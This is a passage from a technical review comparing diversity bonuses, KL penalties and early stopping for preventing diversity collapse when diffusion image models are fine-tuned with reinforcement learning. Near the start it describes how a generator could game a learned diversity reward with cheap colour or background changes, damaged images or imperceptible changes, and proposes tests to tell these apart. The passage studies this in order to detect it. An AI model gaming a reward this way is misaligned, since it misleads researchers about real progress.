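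The effective number of piles is calculated with the same entropy formula as the Vendi score. If a model's 12 images fall into piles of 6, 3 and 3, the effective number is 2.8, and if they fall into piles of 10, 1 and 1, it is 1.8. For each prompt, the model with the higher number wins. A binomial test, which Albuquerque and colleagues also use to compare models, then shows whether the wins could be due to chance. With 60 prompts and no ties, a model would need at least 39 wins for significance at the usual 5% level.

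Assuming that the trained measure has risen, the table shows the expected result for each explanation.

| What the bonus added | Piles by pose, viewpoint, composition or subject | Piles by background and color | Images set aside | Unseen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety in the four main aspects | More | More or unchanged | Unchanged | Higher |
| Cheap real differences | Unchanged | More | Unchanged | Probably higher |
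| Damaged or off-prompt images | Unchanged | Unchanged | More | Probably higher |
| Barely visible changes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

An unseen encoder alone would catch only the last kind of gaming, because new backgrounds and distorted faces are likely to move its embeddings too. The boxes check composition automatically and don't change when only the tint or background changes. But they miss a turned head, and a generator could vary them by shifting the same figure around the frame, so the test also needs people to sort the images.

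The GenEval pipeline that He and colleagues used already detects objects and their positions, so researchers could apply the box measure to similar images with little extra work. They should leave out prompts that specify where an object must go. Sorting takes more work, since 60 prompts require 720 sorting tasks if three people do each of the four kinds of sorting. Khanuja and colleagues collected about 2,400 ratings for T-DIG, so a study of this size is realistic, although sorting 24 images takes longer than rating two sets of four. Researchers would also need to train each model several times, because a difference between two single runs could come from the random seed.

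## Diversity bonuses compared with KL penalties and early stopping

A trainer can also limit diversity collapse without a bonus, by adding a KL penalty or stopping training early. Neither method requires an embedding network or comparisons between images generated from the same prompt. A bonus is therefore worth the extra work only if it gives more variety than these methods at the same image quality.

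### What each tool protects

At the optimum under a KL penalty, two images with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the base model, whatever the value of β. In *GARDO*, He and colleagues count this as a failure when the base model rarely produces one of two equally good images, because that image then stays rare.

Early stopping limits the total change to the model, in any direction. A diversity bonus rewards varied outputs regardless of what the base model produced. The table applies the earlier formulas to two views of a portrait, using either a KL penalty with β = 0.05 or the simple bonus with λ = 0.5.

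| Second view's share in the base model | Its reward relative to the first view | Share with the KL penalty | Share with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 lower | 12% | 40% |
| 5% | Equal | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.3 lower | 0.01% | 20% |

In the simplified theory, stopping training at the right moment gives the same shares as the KL penalty. The last row shows the weakness of the bonus, which makes a rare and clearly worse kind of image four times as common.

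A stronger penalty could match the bonus in the first row, because β = 0.25 also gives a 60–40 split. But it would also limit other improvements. Suppose half of the base model's pictures of each view are slightly blurred, and a sharp picture gets 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.25, the model would still blur 40% of its pictures. A bonus that depends only on the view would let training remove the blur completely. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a better trade-off from a bonus.

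*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes an identity that shows why the penalty helps with variety at all:

−KL(π ‖ π_base) = entropy of π + average of log π_base(x) over images from π

The entropy term in the KL penalty rewards spread, and the second term rewards images that are likely under the base model. If the base model produces two views in proportions 95% to 5%, moving to an even split raises the entropy by 0.49 but lowers the second term by 1.32, so the penalty discourages the even split.

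He and colleagues cite several papers for the formula of the penalised optimum, including *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). The formula alone gives some support to that title, because when β is small compared with the differences in reward, the best solution to the penalised problem is to produce nearly identical images. A better training algorithm would then only reach collapse sooner.

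The title is too broad if it is meant to cover every penalty strength. With β = 0.5, the second view in the first row would keep a 45% share, but training would achieve only a tenth of the possible reward gain from choosing the better view.

### Why the penalty is weak in the early steps

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty is weakest in the early denoising steps, which set the image's layout and where variety is most at risk. The trainer divides each step's penalty by the noise variance, which is largest in those steps. A given shift in the predicted centre is therefore penalized least early on and most in the late steps, where only details remain.

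Their formulas show how large the difference is. The noise level at time t is a · √(t/(1 − t)), where a is a constant and t falls from 1 to 0 during generation. Substituting this into their expression for the penalty gives

penalty at one step = constant · (1 − t)/t · ‖v − v_base‖²

where v and v_base are the directions that the two networks predict. The factor (1 − t)/t is 0.11 at t = 0.9, 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.1. A change in direction at t = 0.9 therefore costs 1/81 as much as an equal change at t = 0.1.

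Liu and colleagues replace the KL penalty with half the squared gap between the two models' predicted centres, without dividing by the variance. They call this a Wasserstein constraint, after a distance that measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It applies only to the first four steps.

With their noise schedule, the new constraint gives equal weight to equal changes in direction when the steps are equally long. The emphasis on early steps therefore comes partly from removing the variance and partly from switching the constraint off after step four. Four steps are 40% of the ten used to train SD3.5-M, but two-thirds of the six used for FLUX.1-dev. Extending the constraint to more steps increased diversity further, but the gains were limited.

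Dividing by the variance is reasonable in itself, because the step penalties add up to the KL divergence between the two models' whole denoising paths, and a shift that is small compared with the noise changes the distribution very little. The problem is that a model can lose layouts without adding much to the KL divergence. If it has eight equally common layouts and drops seven, the KL divergence between the finished images is only ln 8, or about 2.1. Small changes to texture across the picture can add up to far more. A single β then has to be large enough to protect the layouts and small enough to allow better detail, and a separate constraint on the early steps avoids that conflict.

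This reasoning supports the design, but the main experiments don't test it against an ordinary KL penalty. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of the baseline because they found it slowed the improvement in quality so much that they considered a comparison infeasible. But slow improvement doesn't rule out a good trade-off between quality and diversity, and they could have compared the methods at the quality levels the penalised model reached.

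According to *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, an earlier method by Barceló and colleagues (2024) fine-tunes only the later denoising steps to preserve high-level diversity.

### Using checkpoints as an early-stopping baseline

During training, researchers save copies of the model called checkpoints. Each checkpoint from plain GRPO is the model that stopping at that point would have produced, so together the checkpoints form the early-stopping baseline. On a plot of diversity against reward, they trace a curve that starts at the base model and usually moves towards higher reward and lower diversity.

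Comparing only the final models can be misleading. Suppose plain GRPO has a reward of 0.7 and a diversity of 0.5 after 300 steps, and a reward of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.35 after 1,000. A new method that reaches a reward of 0.7 and a diversity of 0.5 after 1,000 steps is more diverse than the final GRPO model, but stopping GRPO after 300 steps would have given the same result. A new method beats early stopping only if it is more diverse than the plain GRPO checkpoint with the same reward.

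DiverseGRPO's comparison comes close to this standard because its baseline has no penalty. With PickScore as the reward on SD3.5-M, the full method and the baseline had almost equal PickScores, but the full method's DreamSim diversity was 19% higher, so it did better than early stopping at that level of quality.

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues compared diversity using DRIFT checkpoints with slightly higher rewards than the baseline's, and compared rewards using DRIFT checkpoints with slightly higher DreamSim diversity. If they chose checkpoints this way for their main results, the plain GRPO columns below represent early stopping.

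| Model and quality reward | DreamSim at similar reward: GRPO | GRPO with KL | DRIFT | Reward at similar DreamSim: GRPO | GRPO with KL | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, PickScore | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.570 | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.919 |
| SD1.5, HPSv2 | 0.425 | 0.434 | 0.574 | 0.541 | 0.596 | 0.925 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.469 | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.913 |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv2 | 0.387 | 0.403 | 0.446 | 0.772 | 0.791 | 0.900 |

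The base model in the first row has a reward of 0.27 and a diversity of 0.748. The diversity and reward listed for DRIFT may come from different models.

On this reading, the KL penalty gives 2% to 9% more diversity than early stopping, and DRIFT gives 15% to 50% more. In the first row, the penalty has higher diversity than early stopping at similar reward, but lower reward at similar diversity. Either the two curves cross, or the matching was too rough to separate them. DRIFT leads in every row on both comparisons, but these comparisons rely on DreamSim, which DRIFT trains on. Its lead over the penalty was much smaller on some held-out measures.

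Liu and colleagues also tested Nabla-GFlowNet, which trains a model to sample from the base distribution reweighted by reward. The optimum under a KL penalty is the same kind of distribution. On SD1.5 with PickScore, Nabla-GFlowNet had a diversity of 0.419 and a reward of 0.557, almost the same as GRPO with the KL penalty. This fits the view that the target distribution itself limits variety, although the strength of the reweighting also matters.

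### GARDO compared with an ordinary KL penalty

He and colleagues compared GARDO with an ordinary KL penalty applied to every image, with β = 0.01. That run also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without a penalty, leaving out this division raised diversity only slightly on GenEval, from 15.6 to 15.9, and somewhat more on text rendering, from 18.2 to 19.4.

| Model | GenEval score | Diversity | HPSv3 | Text score | Diversity | HPSv3 |
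|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, no KL | 0.95 | 15.60 | 6.73 | 0.93 | 18.15 | 8.11 |
| GRPO with KL, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 21.73 | 10.17 | 0.86 | 21.32 | 9.89 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 | 0.91 | 19.89 | 9.22 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 | 0.92 | 21.60 | 9.75 |

On GenEval, the ordinary KL penalty kept almost all of the base model's diversity (21.84) but lost much of the gain in task score. GARDO reached the full score with more diversity. On text rendering, the two had nearly the same diversity, but GARDO had a higher task score.

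On GenEval, the KL-penalised model beat GARDO on four of the five image-quality measures that neither model trained on, including HPSv3, an advantage that the task scores don't reflect. GARDO led only on CLIPScore. Someone who cares more about attractive pictures than exact object counts might prefer the KL-penalised model.

He and colleagues don't report how diverse plain GRPO was when its GenEval score passed 0.81, so they don't compare the penalty with early stopping. If diversity fell in proportion to the rise in score, it would have been about 18.3 at that point, well below the penalised model's 21.73.

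Their experiments with DiffusionNFT suggest that early stopping might do even worse than that. With β = 0.04, the model's GenEval score rose from 0.72 at step 400 to 0.90 at step 1,200, while its diversity fell only from 13.87 to 13.70. The base model's diversity was 21.84, so nearly all of the loss came in the first 400 steps. Stopping at step 400 instead of 1,200 would have preserved almost no extra diversity, though it would have kept image quality higher, since HPSv3 later fell from 11.51 to 10.04.

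In the same experiment, comparing the methods at a fixed number of steps put the penalty at a disadvantage. Giving the penalised model three times as much training closed most of the gap between its 0.72 and GARDO's 0.95. GARDO still had slightly more diversity, at 14.57.

A KL penalty can also keep a model from learning to do things that the base model can't. He and colleagues trained models on a counting task with prompts for one to nine objects. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 41% with β = 0.04, 56% with β = 0.01, and 77% with both GARDO and plain GRPO, which has no penalty. On prompts for ten objects, which were not in the training set, GARDO reached 38%, compared with 27% for β = 0.01 and 28% for plain GRPO. The weaker penalty therefore hardly affected how well the skill carried over.

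### LOOP, a method with neither tool

*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses neither a diversity bonus nor a KL penalty. Its method, leave-one-out proximal policy optimization (LOOP), generates up to four images per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the other images from each image's reward. Each image's reward still measures only its own quality, so this is not leave-one-out credit for a set, despite the name. The comparison method, DDPO, is a form of proximal policy optimization that uses one image per prompt.

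LOOP raised the aesthetics score on Stable Diffusion 2 to 7.71, compared with 6.68 for DDPO. It also scored higher on prompts that specify each object's color, at 0.786 compared with 0.682.

Gupta and colleagues omit the KL penalty, citing Black and colleagues' finding that it made no difference to final performance. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) suggesting that a model trained on its own samples stays close to the base model anyway. But performance here means reward, which doesn't measure variety. The collapsed *Flow-GRPO* model was also trained on its own samples, so such training doesn't prevent collapse by itself.

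The LOOP paper considers whether dropping the KL penalty reduces diversity, but its results on this are qualitative and can't establish how much variety LOOP keeps compared with PPO. LOOP could plausibly keep more, because less noisy updates could bring the same gain in reward with less random drift away from the base model. Any such benefit probably wouldn't hold over GRPO, which already compares several images per prompt. LOOP's advantage estimate is essentially GRPO's without the division by the standard deviation, and GARDO's experiments suggest that this omission alone preserves only a little variety.

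### Whether the penalties had a fair test

Neither DRIFT nor GARDO was compared with a carefully tuned KL penalty. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues list a single KL weight, β = 0.001, for both models and both quality rewards, but they set DRIFT's λ separately for each model and tried other values.

The FID results suggest that β = 0.001 was too weak for SD3.5-M. A KL penalty is mainly meant to keep the output close to the base model's, which FID can measure. In the larger test with PickScore, FID from the base model was 47.3 for plain GRPO, 42.4 with the penalty and 36.3 for DRIFT, so the penalised model had drifted further than the one with the bonus. On SD1.5, the penalty kept the output closest to the base model's, with an FID of 18.1 compared with 22.1 for DRIFT and 23.7 for plain GRPO, but DRIFT still had more variety within prompts.

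GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the division has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The penalised runs in the *GARDO* table used a β ten times as high and did not include this division, which may explain why the penalty preserved so much more variety there.

He et al. also tried only one strength of the ordinary penalty on GenEval and text rendering. A value between 0 and 0.01 might have given a task score near 0.9 with only a moderate loss of diversity. To settle the question, researchers would have to train with several values of β and λ, save checkpoints throughout, and compare the best diversity each method achieves at each reward level.

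### Combining the tools

The clearest evidence for combining a diversity bonus with a KL penalty comes from the GenEval experiment by Passaro and colleagues. The bonus raised diversity at the same KL weight and the same task score, so neither early stopping nor a difference in KL weight can explain the gain.

In GARDO's experiments, the selective penalty alone preserved less diversity than the ordinary KL penalty on both tasks, but adding the diversity term more than made up the difference. One reason for the lower diversity may be that GARDO replaces the penalty's reference model, initially the base model, with a recent copy of the model in training at least once every 100 gradient steps. This limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the base model. If training reached the penalised optimum before each replacement, n rounds with penalty weight β would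 have the same effect as a single round with weight β/n, so twenty rounds at β = 0.04 would be like one at 0.002. The moving reference makes it easier to learn new skills, but it no longer keeps the model close to the base model's proportions, so something else has to maintain variety.

A penalty that stays tied to the base model can correct a weakness of the bonus. Adding the β = 0.05 penalty to the bonus in the two-view example moves the second view's share from 40% to 42% in the first row, from 50% to 38% in the second, and from 20% to 14% in the third. The penalty pulls every row towards the base model, which suppresses the worse view but also holds back the equally good one.

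A KL penalty works best against images that the base model almost never makes. If a distorted face is a million times less likely under the base model than an ordinary one, the penalty gives it a disadvantage of β · ln(1,000,000) in reward at the optimum. For β = 0.05 that is 0.69, more than the largest bonus available in the example. For β = 0.001 it is only 0.014, which would hardly matter. The penalty puts a good composition at the same disadvantage if the base model makes it just as rarely.

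Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and so needs careful tuning. They propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the outcomes' final probabilities proportional to their rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would settle at 53% and 47%. The penalty then only has to keep the model close to the base model. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute, but trainers could estimate how common each kind of image is by clustering, as DiverseGRPO does for its bonus.

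Early stopping requires nothing extra and works with any of these methods, because every run produces checkpoints. The DiffusionNFT results suggest that it is mainly useful for protecting image quality, since most of the variety may be gone before anyone would think to stop training.
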